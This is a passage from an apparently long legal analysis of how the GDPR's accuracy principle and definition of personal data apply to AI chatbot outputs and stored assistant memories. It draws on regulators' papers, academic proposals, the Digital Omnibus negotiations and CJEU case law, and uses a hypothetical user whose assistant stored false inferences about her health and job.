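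A general warning about mistakes helps even less with memory than with ordinary answers. It might prompt Anna to check a reply, but the model still uses the stored guess as if it were a fact.

Anna could also fill the gap in the Holmen complaint by naming reasonable steps that the provider failed to take. The software could have checked whether the user's own messages supported a statement before saving it. It could also have stored "asked about metformin" instead of a diagnosis. Such steps would sometimes fail, but requiring them is much more modest than requiring a language model never to make anything up about anyone.

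Anna's case is weaker in other respects. Holmen feared that people in his town would read the story and believe it, whereas Anna may be the only person who sees her entries. A provider could again argue that a rough guess is accurate enough for suggesting recipes. It could also point out that Anna can open, edit or delete the entry, which neither Schrems nor Holmen could do with ChatGPT's answers. But the accuracy principle applies before anyone complains, and a delete button does little to help with a statement that the memory page does not show.

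Article 16 covers inaccurate personal data whatever their source. It therefore covers the nurse entry, even though the Working Party was writing about profiles that controllers derive from data and nothing in Anna's data led to this entry. The nurse entry may even be easier to challenge than the diabetes entry, because the provider can't defend it as a reasonable estimate, as the surgery could with its heart disease profile.

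Anna loses most of these advantages if the false statement is in the model's weights, because the provider could then give her much the same answer OpenAI gave Schrems.

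## The view that accuracy rules do not fit generated statements

OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct a wrong date of birth, and noyb treated this as proof that ChatGPT breaks the law. Some regulators and scholars think OpenAI's position has some merit. A bank can find and correct a wrong entry in its customer file, but a language model has no such entry. Its output is a probable continuation of text, which may or may not be true. Many of its uses, such as drafting a story, don't require correct facts about anyone. These arguments arose from answers about people in a model's training data, and they are much weaker when applied to a stored memory like Anna's.

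### Whether a model contains records of people

The fullest argument that a model holds no records is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's supervisory authority, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. The paper starts with tokens, the fragments into which software splits text before a model processes it. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns how likely one token is to follow another. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). The Commissioner argues that this is a pattern in the German language and not information about a woman named Mia Müller.

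The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each can point to a particular person, or to something that belongs to one. A fragment such as "ller" doesn't point to anyone, so the Commissioner concludes that a model contains no personal data, that storing one is not processing under the GDPR, and that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model itself. Denmark's authority had already compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

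On this reading, someone who gets false information about themselves from a chatbot can demand access, rectification and erasure for the input and output, but can't make the provider change the model. So noyb could ask OpenAI to delete the false story about Holmen, but not to fine-tune the model until its statements about him were accurate.

The argument from tokens seems too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file. The numbers in a text file refer to nobody individually, but together they can spell out a medical record. The Commissioner answers a similar objection, about encryption, by saying that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas no key can restore all the training texts from a model. That is true of the training data as a whole, but researchers have made models reproduce parts of it.

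The Commissioner doubts that this matters legally. Under the Court's case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the person by means that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and checking the results requires the training data, since the model might have produced a match by coincidence. One research team said its attack cost $200, but the Commissioner points out that this paid only for the queries, not for the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

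But users can get a celebrity's birthday from a chatbot without an attack, and Schrems knew that the date was wrong without seeing the training data. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, sums up a common reaction to the Hamburg paper as "If it comes out, it must be in there" in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024).

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addressed the Irish authority's question of whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that such data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data went into it: that someone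 could extract the data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain them through queries, "intentionally or not", which covers ordinary questions as well as attacks.

The controller has to show that its measures to make a model anonymous were effective. If an authority can't confirm this, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also accepts that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically, so the law still applies to a wrong birthday that the model guessed. National authorities are supposed to take the "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, while the Hamburg paper was meant to stimulate debate.

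Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measured how much models retain about named people. The study covered 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people, all with entries in the public database Wikidata, and five facts about each, such as their occupation and place of birth. It checked whether a model scored the true value higher than 100 false alternatives, after adjusting for what the model would predict for an unnamed person or someone with a similar name. For one of Meta's smaller Llama models, the average success rate on a strict measure was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When success with any one of eleven wordings was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80% for every type of fact. Eleven attempts make a chance success more likely, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

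Given these results, it is hard to claim that models never contain information about individuals. The results are weaker evidence that models contain information about Anna, who has no Wikidata entry and may appear in very few training texts.

Not all German regulators followed Hamburg. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg noted that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal authority, the BfDI, was still collecting views the following summer through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). The Swiss law firm VISCHER proposed a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). Under this position, whether a model contains personal data depends on who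 writes the prompts and who can see the output, so the same model could contain personal data for one company and not for another.

### Whether generated text states a fact

Christakis's own argument doesn't depend on Hamburg being right about what a model contains. Christakis argues that a language model has no "discrete, retrievable records" about individuals. It predicts one word after another, and can produce a false birthday by accident. There is no stored date to keep correct between answers, and the next user may get a different one. Applying the accuracy requirement to a model in the same way as to an organisation's records "may be neither feasible nor appropriate". CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, funded the study, which Christakis describes as independent.

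OpenAI has told users much the same thing. In passages that Christakis quotes, it describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who has learned from a lot of study without storing the materials in her head. If OpenAI can't correct a mistake about someone, that person can ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's output. OpenAI made the same defence when it told Schrems that factual accuracy was still a research problem.

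The best legal support for that defence is the phrase "every reasonable step". Christakis suggests that a step may not be reasonable if it is technically unfeasible or far too expensive, and retraining a model after each complaint could be both. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive, made a similar point in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, where he compared correcting individual errors to "playing whack-a-mole with a probability engine".

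Christakis argues that providers still have duties. They can filter outputs, check statements about people against outside sources, and look for an approved removal request before generating text about someone. This approach follows EU case law on search engines, which must act on requests within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Under this approach, the duty applies to the output and grows as the technology improves. A provider that could not reasonably have prevented a mistake in April 2024 may be expected to prevent it now that chatbots can search the web.

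Calling the output a probability does not help this view much either. A sentence that accuses Holmen of murder means the same thing whether a journalist wrote it or a model predicted it, and the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce expected that users would believe such output. Christakis regards the warnings in chatbots as "explainers" that teach people how the system works, but noyb's objection to disclaimers still applies to them.

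Critics also worried that the Hamburg approach would leave people with no remedy. Christakis quotes Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, who argued that providers would escape responsibility for inaccurate outputs about public figures. Christakis replies that the Hamburg approach expressly keeps people's rights over outputs, and thinks the objection may concern companies that supply a model to other businesses. That reply seems right but incomplete, because a right to correct one output does little good if the model repeats the mistake in the next chat.

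### How accuracy depends on purpose

This view's argument from purpose fits most easily into existing law, because Article 5(1)(d) ties accuracy to the purposes of the processing. It would make little sense to hold a tool for drafting fiction to the same standard as a land register, which exists so that strangers can rely on it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's supervisory authority, developed this idea in draft guidance in April 2024. According to Christakis, the ICO said that a model that helps game designers with storylines may link real people to invented events, but a model that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate. Christakis adds translation, grammar correction and brainstorming to the low-risk uses.

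One assistant does all of these things, so when a user asks for somebody's date of birth, the provider can't easily tell whether it is for a short story or a visa application. The ICO wanted developers, the businesses that use their models and the end users to communicate clearly about what a model is for, and Christakis agrees that providers should be clearer about this. But it is hard to derive a low standard of accuracy from a purpose as broad as "helping with anything".

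The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) accept that accuracy depends on the specific purpose, but still state that if a provider expects a model to output personal data, those outputs should comply with the accuracy principle, and the provider should already consider them when collecting training data. The draft recommends that providers use official and well-maintained sources where possible, record when they collected the data, and check it before training, including by spot-checking random samples for factual accuracy.

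These steps would help against errors that a model picks up from unreliable websites. They would do less against fabrication, since a model can mix true details with invented ones, as in the story about Holmen. The EDPB also concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting this but objects that it doesn't always adjust its requirements to match.

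The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. They cover data that private companies scrape from outside sources, not a company's own data, so they don't directly govern what an assistant derives from Anna's chats.

### Applying the arguments to stored memory

A saved memory such as "User has type 2 diabetes" is the sort of record that Christakis says a model lacks. It is a separate piece of text that belongs to one account, and the software retrieves it whenever it seems relevant. A footnote in the study distinguishes personal data in the training set from data in the model's context, where the saved memory ends up. OpenAI's contrast between learning machines and databases leads to the same result, because a list of saved memories works like a database even if the model that wrote it doesn't.

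The provider can't rely on the Hamburg paper either. The Hamburg Commissioner describes a chatbot as a system with several parts, in which other software may add information from a database to the prompt before the model processes it. Rights apply to those database queries as well as to outputs. Data protection law therefore covers Anna's entry even under Hamburg's own distinction.

The argument from probability is weaker for a stored entry, but it doesn't fail completely. Because a model writes the entries, no provider can guarantee that the next one will be true. This may excuse some mistakes when the model makes them, but it can't excuse keeping them, since someone can now find the sentence and change it. The provider's software also stored the entry in order to rely on it later.

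The provider can rely on purpose to excuse some errors in trivial entries. If "User likes Nirvana" is slightly wrong, the worst result is probably a bad playlist. The diabetes entry has no such limited purpose, because the assistant may use it for recipes today and for a letter to an insurer next month. Memory is also much closer to the ICO's example of a summary of customer complaints than to its example of a game storyline, because memory is meant to condense what a real person has told the company.

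The view is stronger where the assistant stores no readable sentence about Anna. Memory software often turns stored text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, to find passages related to a new question. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even in a form that only machines can read, so a vector stored under Anna's account is probably personal data. If the original sentence is stored with it, the provider can correct the sentence and recalculate the vector. But a system could keep only numbers that steer its suggestions towards low-sugar food. Anna could show that the suggestions were wrong for her, but she couldn't point to a false statement in the numbers.

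If Anna deletes the entry but keeps the metformin conversation, the assistant can infer the diabetes again from that conversation without saving it. The false statement then exists only while the assistant is writing a reply. This is close to what Christakis describes, and correcting one reply won't stop the next from repeating the error. Checking for a removal request would be easier here than for a stranger in the training data, because the provider knows whose account it is. But the provider might then have to keep a note that Anna does not have diabetes, which is also information about her health.

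A provider could also personalise an assistant through training, for example by adjusting a small, separate set of weights on one user's chats. Hamburg's reasoning looks weakest for such a set. The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice can't be anonymous. Christakis notes that a large model trained on a small dataset can preserve all of it, like a compressed file. Anna still couldn't edit the diabetes out of her set of weights, but the provider could discard it and train a new one on corrected data without changing other users' weights.

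That option would be far more expensive for a shared model trained on millions of users' chats, and one question about metformin would be very hard to trace. An authority could ask the provider for evidence that nobody can extract the information from the model. If the provider had that evidence, the model would hold no personal data about Anna, and the accuracy principle would not apply to it. Otherwise, the principle could apply to a mistake that nobody yet knows how to correct reliably.

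## The view that the law must change

Some critics of the GDPR want people to have rights over how a company reaches a conclusion about them, whether or not the conclusion is true. Others, including the European Commission and much of the technology industry, think the law already makes it too hard to use personal data for AI. The proposals for stronger rights are still mostly academic papers. The changes industry wants are in the Digital Omnibus, a bill partway through the EU's legislative process.

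### A right to reasonable inferences

The best-known proposal for new rights is *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford. They argued that inferences are "economy class" personal data under the GDPR, because the rights to see, correct, delete, object to and transfer data are all weaker for a company's inferences than for data the person supplied. They traced this partly to the EU's Court of Justice, which had treated data protection law as a check on the data used in an assessment and had left the quality of the assessment to other laws.

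Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted a new right covering high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions, and are used to make important decisions. A score predicting that a job applicant will soon resign would be an example.

Before using such an inference, the company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question. It would also have to show that its data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable, which would also help them contest an automated decision based on it.

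The idea had a precedent in Germany's data protection act, which already required the data behind a credit score to be demonstrably relevant and the scoring method to be scientifically recognised.

Anna's diabetes entry would do badly under these tests. A question about a drug is a doubtful basis for a statement about the asker's health, since people also ask on behalf of relatives. The statement may be relevant to recipes but not to a job application the assistant helps her write. To show that its method was reliable, the provider would need to know how often such guesses are right. If 70 of every 100 users who ask about metformin take it themselves, "User may take metformin" would be a fair note, but "User has type 2 diabetes" would be wrong for roughly 30 of the 100, plus anyone who takes the drug for another condition.

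The nurse entry would fail immediately because the provider could not name any data behind it. But the provider doesn't know when its model is making something up, so it couldn't promise to justify each sentence in advance. It would have to justify the memory system as a whole, using error rates like those researchers have begun to measure.

This remedy doesn't fit Anna's problem well. Wachter and Mittelstadt aimed it at predictions and opinions because these are hard to disprove. Both of Anna's entries are statements of fact, and she knows they are false. A strict reading of the definition of a high-risk inference might exclude them. The definition better fits the memory entry that Dash and colleagues found about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. That user may not know whether the description is right, but could still object that an assistant has no good reason to keep it.

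### The accuracy trap and inferential validity

Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026), in *From Defense to Advocacy*, describe a related weakness they call the "accuracy trap". People can correct the facts in a company's records but can't challenge what the company concludes from them. In one of their examples, an AI system infers someone's health from accurate shopping records, and a lender uses the inference to refuse a loan. The customer has no error to correct, because they did buy those things.

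The trap seems less complete in the EU than this suggests, since the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines let people correct conclusions as well as the data behind them. The researchers' main example of an accuracy rule is an American law on credit reports, and they acknowledge that existing laws do not completely neglect inference. The trap better describes cases where the conclusion is true. If Anna did have diabetes, she could not use the accuracy principle to complain that the assistant had worked it out. She would need other rules, such as the restrictions on health data.

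Wei and colleagues propose software rather than a new right. Their "privacy advocacy agents" would show users what others could infer about them and help them suppress those inferences or use them to their advantage. Such an agent might have warned Anna that her metformin question seemed to be about herself, but it would also have had to guess about her health to do so.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that the institution using an inference should have to show three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that the system measures what it is meant to measure. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting studied, and external validity means that the conclusion also holds for the people and circumstances to which the institution applies it.

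Their argument explains why more data may not rescue a bad inference. Let *o* stand for everything in the records and *z* for the hidden fact that the system is trying to infer. A model of both can be written as

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) describes the records and q(z | o) is the model's assumption about how they relate to the hidden fact. Without some restriction on q, every choice of it fits the records equally well. For Anna, *o* is her chats and *z* is who in her family has diabetes. One model could assume that people who ask about metformin are patients, and another that half of them are relatives. A request for a low-sugar cake fits both assumptions, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A message mentioning "my prescription" would help, and so would asking Anna.

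Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution that makes a claim about a person to write a "Validity Case" stating the claim, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. If the justification failed, the institution would have to restrict its use of the claim, find better evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it had affected. The person could ask for a review without proving what was true about them. This would help a user whom an assistant has labelled anxious or careless, since such labels are hard to disprove.

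The proposal covers services that materially affect people's rights or opportunities. An assistant choosing recipes for Anna would probably fall outside it. If the assistant passed the diabetes entry to an insurer, the insurer would have to justify relying on it, and citing the assistant's memory alone would make a poor Validity Case.

### Objections to new rights over inferences

One objection is that a company that explains its data and methods in detail may reveal trade secrets about how its product works. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognised that trade secret law could obstruct their proposed right. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential parts. With an assistant's memory, much of the most useful explanation is the user's own message, which isn't a trade secret. Anna would learn most of what she needs if the entry came with a link to her metformin chat.

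Free expression is a harder problem because an inference about a person is often an opinion. A legal duty to justify opinions in advance would be alarming if it applied to journalists, or to a user asking an assistant what to make of a politician. The GDPR already requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Limiting the right to important decisions would also avoid many of these conflicts, since an insurer that keeps a private file on Anna is not taking part in public debate. This limit would be harder to apply to an assistant, which can use the same stored sentence to make an automated decision and to write an essay.

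Providers would also complain about the workload. An assistant can store dozens of entries about a single user, so nobody could write a legal justification for each one. Testing the whole system is more realistic, but checking inferences about health could require a provider to collect more health data. A large company could probably afford such tests more easily than a start-up.

Another objection is that people already have most of these rights, as noyb's reading of the accuracy principle implies. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. Mukundan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, covering testing and the assumptions behind the data. A general assistant often won't count as high-risk, however. The Court of Justice has also interpreted several rights more generously since 2019.

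For Anna's two entries, this objection seems largely right. A new right would add more where an inference is true but intrusive, or where nobody can tell whether it is true. A duty to justify inferences beforehand would also protect people who never discover what an assistant has stored about them and so cannot ask for a correction.

### The Digital Omnibus from proposal to Council position

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The package was meant to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). It covered cookies, cybersecurity and AI rules as well as the GDPR. The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules and make the EU more competitive without weakening existing protections (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

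The Council, which represents member states' governments, must agree on a final text with the elected European Parliament. The Council's first draft removed much of what the Commission wanted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the removal of changes to the definition of personal data and to the rules on automated decisions.

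The Council changed its mind more than once about whether companies could rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. The Commission had proposed allowing this in an Article 88c, and the EU's data protection bodies had supported the idea if the law added safeguards. The Council's draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the article, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe (2026). Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that the idea was back five weeks later.

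The Council had planned to settle its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency. By September a leaked draft contained the AI rule as Article 88bis. On 7 October the governments' ambassadors failed to agree, but they approved a revised text two weeks later. That text is the 179-page document ST 14756/26, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

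*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and an assessment of the likely effects, and privacy was not its main complaint.

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Council's position. Its information on the October text comes mainly from KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German website about AI.

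| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of personal data | Information is not personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person | Keeps the current definition, but adds Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers |
| Special category data | A new exception for developing and operating AI | Keeps an exception for data that are present only incidentally; companies must delete such data when they find them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |
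| Access requests | Companies can refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data | Makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests |
| Automated decisions | Rewrites Article 22 as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed | Dropped the rewrite in its first draft |
| Legal basis for AI | Article 88c: legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis: legitimate interest, with the existing right to object |

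### What the changes would mean for stored inferences

Neither version of the definition would take Anna's memory entries outside the GDPR, because the provider knows whose account they belong to. The two versions differ when the provider shares the entries. Suppose it replaces her name with a number and gives "User 4471 has type 2 diabetes" to a market research firm. Under Article 25a, the sentence would not be personal data for that firm if the firm couldn't identify her, so she would have no right under the GDPR to have the firm correct it. If the firm passed the sentence to a company that could identify her, the GDPR would apply again. A contractor that processes data on the provider's behalf would remain covered.

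The law firm Noerr regrets that the Council abandoned the Commission's definition of personal data. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* argues that it is right in principle to ask whether a particular company can identify someone. A company that can't tell who a record describes would also find it hard to answer that person's requests. But one company may easily link a name to a code that means nothing to another, and companies can pass on a false health record many times before one of them links it to a name.

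The exception for special category data is harder to apply to memory. It is mainly meant for health details and similar information that end up in training data by accident. However, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, also mentioned data retained in an AI system, which could arguably include a memory entry. A provider that had trained its assistant not to store health information might say that Anna's diabetes entry was stored by accident.

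The May draft contained two obstacles to that argument. Its exception did not cover special category data collected through prompts while an AI system is in use, and Anna's question about metformin was a prompt. It also did not cover data the provider needs for its purpose, so a provider could not use the exception to build a health profile deliberately. Even if the exception applied, the provider would have to erase the entry after identifying it. Latvia objected to the whole idea for a different reason, arguing in comments to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that an exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

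Changes to access requests could matter to Anna because an assistant's visible memory can be incomplete, and a formal request may be her best chance of finding the rest. If she wanted the data for a lawsuit against an insurer, the Commission's wording might let the provider claim that she was abusing her right. Under that wording, the provider could have made the same claim about the participants who requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them to Dash and colleagues. KIberblick notes that the Council's press release does not specify how far the Council's own version would go.

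The Commission's rewrite of Article 22 would have allowed an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision instead. An insurer could have used this to defend letting software assess Anna's application. The Council's first draft dropped the rewrite, which left her with the current rules and whatever limits they have.

### The dispute over legitimate interest

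Article 88bis would affect the most stored inferences. Most of the debate is about training, but the article also covers the operation of AI systems, which includes the processing an assistant does to remember its users. Google currently lists consent as the legal basis for Gemini's Memory. A provider with a clear right to rely on legitimate interest instead would have less reason to ask users for consent.

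Supporters say the rule would mainly settle a legal argument. Companies already often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for AI. The EDPB requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the person's interests or rights not override it. Mentioning AI in the law would give companies more certainty that their interest counts as legitimate.

BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* also describes the EU's digital rules as overlapping, fragmented and often contradictory, and says that they hamper innovation. Changing the law could benefit users too. The Commission's recitals, the explanatory passages that introduce an EU law, mention using personal data to make AI outputs more accurate. For example, a provider might need to examine real memory entries to find out how often its assistant mistakes a carer for a patient.

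Some supporters of reform think the Council has not gone far enough. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for leaving too much to the regulators whose strict interpretations had, in its view, made reform necessary. Under the October text, the EDPB is still asked to explain what counts as effective pseudonymisation.

noyb reads Article 88bis very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation says that the law would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as more important than people's rights, even for chats and social media posts from decades ago. It expects the main winners to be large American companies, because few European firms have as much data or money. It also objects that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the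 effects on fundamental rights.

The main disagreement is whether companies would still have to weigh their interest against the user's. KIberblick says they would, because the new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes that test. The May draft supports this reading, since it allowed the processing only "where appropriate" and not where a person's rights override the company's interest. noyb's claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful therefore looks too strong. Its worry about the practical effect is more convincing, because once the law names AI as a legitimate interest, an authority may find it harder to decide that a particular use goes too far.

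noyb also dismisses the Council's safeguards as empty, because the duties and the right to object that Article 88bis mentions exist already. KIberblick reports one difference that would help Anna. The right to object would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis, so she would no longer need to work out which basis the provider had used. On the other hand, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, which the existing one is not.

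Article 88bis concerns whether a provider may process Anna's data at all, and the May draft stated that the GDPR's other principles would still apply. The false entry "User works as a nurse" would therefore breach the accuracy principle as much as it does now. The article would affect an earlier step, when the assistant starts drawing conclusions about users who never agreed to this.

### Negotiations with the European Parliament

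Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, a joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees kept most of an earlier draft's safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. The political camps were still far apart in October, Stroebele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

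EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) called on legislators to reject the package entirely, even after the Council's first draft had removed some of the changes EDRi feared most. National leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026. Parliament must settle its position before it can begin negotiating with the Council, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Until the two agree on a final text, Anna's rights and the supervisory authorities' powers stay as they are.

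## Whether a false inference is personal data, and when it is sensitive data

Anna has rights over a sentence in her assistant's memory only if the sentence is her personal data, meaning information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which makes the final rulings on how to interpret the GDPR, has decided several cases about when information relates to someone. It doesn't seem to have ruled on a statement that a language model invented, but it has ruled on false information from other sources. Its older cases concern the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, which used almost the same definition.

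### When a statement relates to someone

The ruling most useful to a provider is *YS and Others* from 2014. The Dutch immigration service had turned down YS's application for a residence permit as an asylum seeker, and YS asked for a copy of an official's internal document on the case. The document listed facts such as the applicant's nationality and religion, followed by a legal analysis. The CJEU held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists to let people check their data and have mistakes corrected, and an applicant can correct a wrong date of birth but not an official's view of the law.

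A provider could compare its model to that official. Anna's metformin chat would be the facts and "User has type 2 diabetes" would be the analysis, so she would have rights over what she typed but not over the assistant's inference.

The comparison became much harder to defend after the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. Ireland's data protection commissioner declined to investigate, and Nowak lost in three courts before the Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the CJEU.

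The CJEU held that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments, and it relates to a person if its "content, purpose or effect" links it to them. The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways. Their content was an assessment of what he knew, their purpose was to record that assessment, and their effect could be to keep him out of the profession.

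The same test works for Anna. The diabetes entry is about her health, the assistant keeps it to tailor its replies to her, and the entry has already led to a week of low-carbohydrate meals. Any one of these links would be enough. The nurse entry is about her job, and might lead the assistant to give her medical answers written for a professional.

In *Nowak*, the CJEU did not overrule *YS*, but it rejected the kind of argument on which the result in *YS* rested. The commissioner and the Irish government had objected that calling an exam script personal data would give candidates rights to see and correct it. The CJEU replied that these consequences could not affect whether the script was personal data. It still relied on *YS* for the point that people need to see their data to have mistakes corrected, and it contrasted the legal analysis in *YS* with exam scripts, which a candidate can check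 for accuracy. *YS* therefore seems to survive only as a narrow rule about legal reasoning, which would not cover an inference such as "User has type 2 diabetes". Even in *YS*, facts about the applicant in the legal analysis were personal data.

A provider might still try to apply *YS* to the text that many models write while working out an answer. In that text, "People who ask about metformin usually have diabetes" is a generalisation about many people, but "So this user probably has diabetes" is an assessment of Anna, much like an examiner's comment. Custers and Vrabec (2024) make the same distinction in *Tell me something new*. The statement that 55% of teenagers are gamers is not personal data, but becomes personal data when someone applies it to John, a teenager, and gives him a 55% chance of being a gamer.

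### Opinions and identifiability

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español. The SRB later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that it had not told them about this.

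According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a personal opinion is so closely linked to its author that there is no need to examine its content, purpose or effect to establish that it relates to them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* notes that the Court interprets "personal data" in the same way under the GDPR.

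This shortcut covers the opinions Anna types into a chat but not the assistant's guesses about her. The Court reasoned that an opinion expresses its author's thinking, and the diabetes entry doesn't express Anna's. The entry is still personal data, because it meets the test from *Nowak*.

The SRB ruling matters more for whether someone can identify Anna. The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to find out whom they describe. The provider can't use this argument for its own records, since it knows which account each entry belongs to. In *Nowak*, it made no difference whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name, and an account number serves the same purpose.

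If the provider shared Anna's entry under a number instead of her name, the entry might therefore fall outside the GDPR for a recipient that couldn't identify her, even without the proposed Article 25a. But the provider would still have to tell Anna who receives her data, because the Court judged that duty from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection.

### Whether a false statement counts

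These rulings do not require information to be true to count as personal data. In *Nowak*, the CJEU gave the example of an institute that mixes up two exam scripts and credits one candidate with the other's answers. It treated the misattributed answers as inaccurate data about that candidate, which implies that they are still that candidate's personal data.

In *Russmedia*, a Romanian case from December 2025, the CJEU applied the GDPR to an advertisement even though its central claim was false. According to the judgment (CJEU, 2025), an unidentified person had posted the advertisement on an online marketplace, saying that a woman offered sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. She considered it untrue and harmful. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

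The lawyer Per Meyerdierks and Volkswagen's Marek Steffen Jansen argue that not every false statement about a person is personal data, and that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Their article, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, was published in October 2026 by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Discussing the complaint about ChatGPT's invented murder story, they say many lawyers would go straight to asking whether the story breaches the accuracy principle and skip the harder question of whether it is personal data at all.

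There is a good case for some such line. Suppose Anna asks for a comic story in which her prime minister opens a bakery on the Moon. The story names a real person, but nobody would take it as information about that person, so it would be absurd if the prime minister could demand a correction.

A statement outside the definition of personal data loses every protection in the GDPR, not just the duty of accuracy. The CJEU gave this as a reason for reading the definition broadly in *Nowak*. If exam scripts were not personal data, the rules on lawful use, the right to object and the supervisory authority's powers would not apply to them. An openly fictional sexual story about a colleague could seriously harm that colleague, and under *Nowak* a statement's effect can be enough to link it to a person. It seems better to treat the story as personal data but not as inaccurate, because nobody offered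 it as fact. The GDPR's provisions on freedom of expression can then protect ordinary fiction.

It is also unclear who has to take the statement as factual. A user may know that a sentence is part of a game, while the software retrieves it months later and processes it as fact. For stored memory, how the software uses the sentence should matter most, because that is what affects the user.

Both of Anna's entries count as personal data even under Meyerdierks and Jansen's test. The nurse entry is invented, but it is written as a statement of fact, and the assistant relies on it as fact.

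### Role-play characters and relatives

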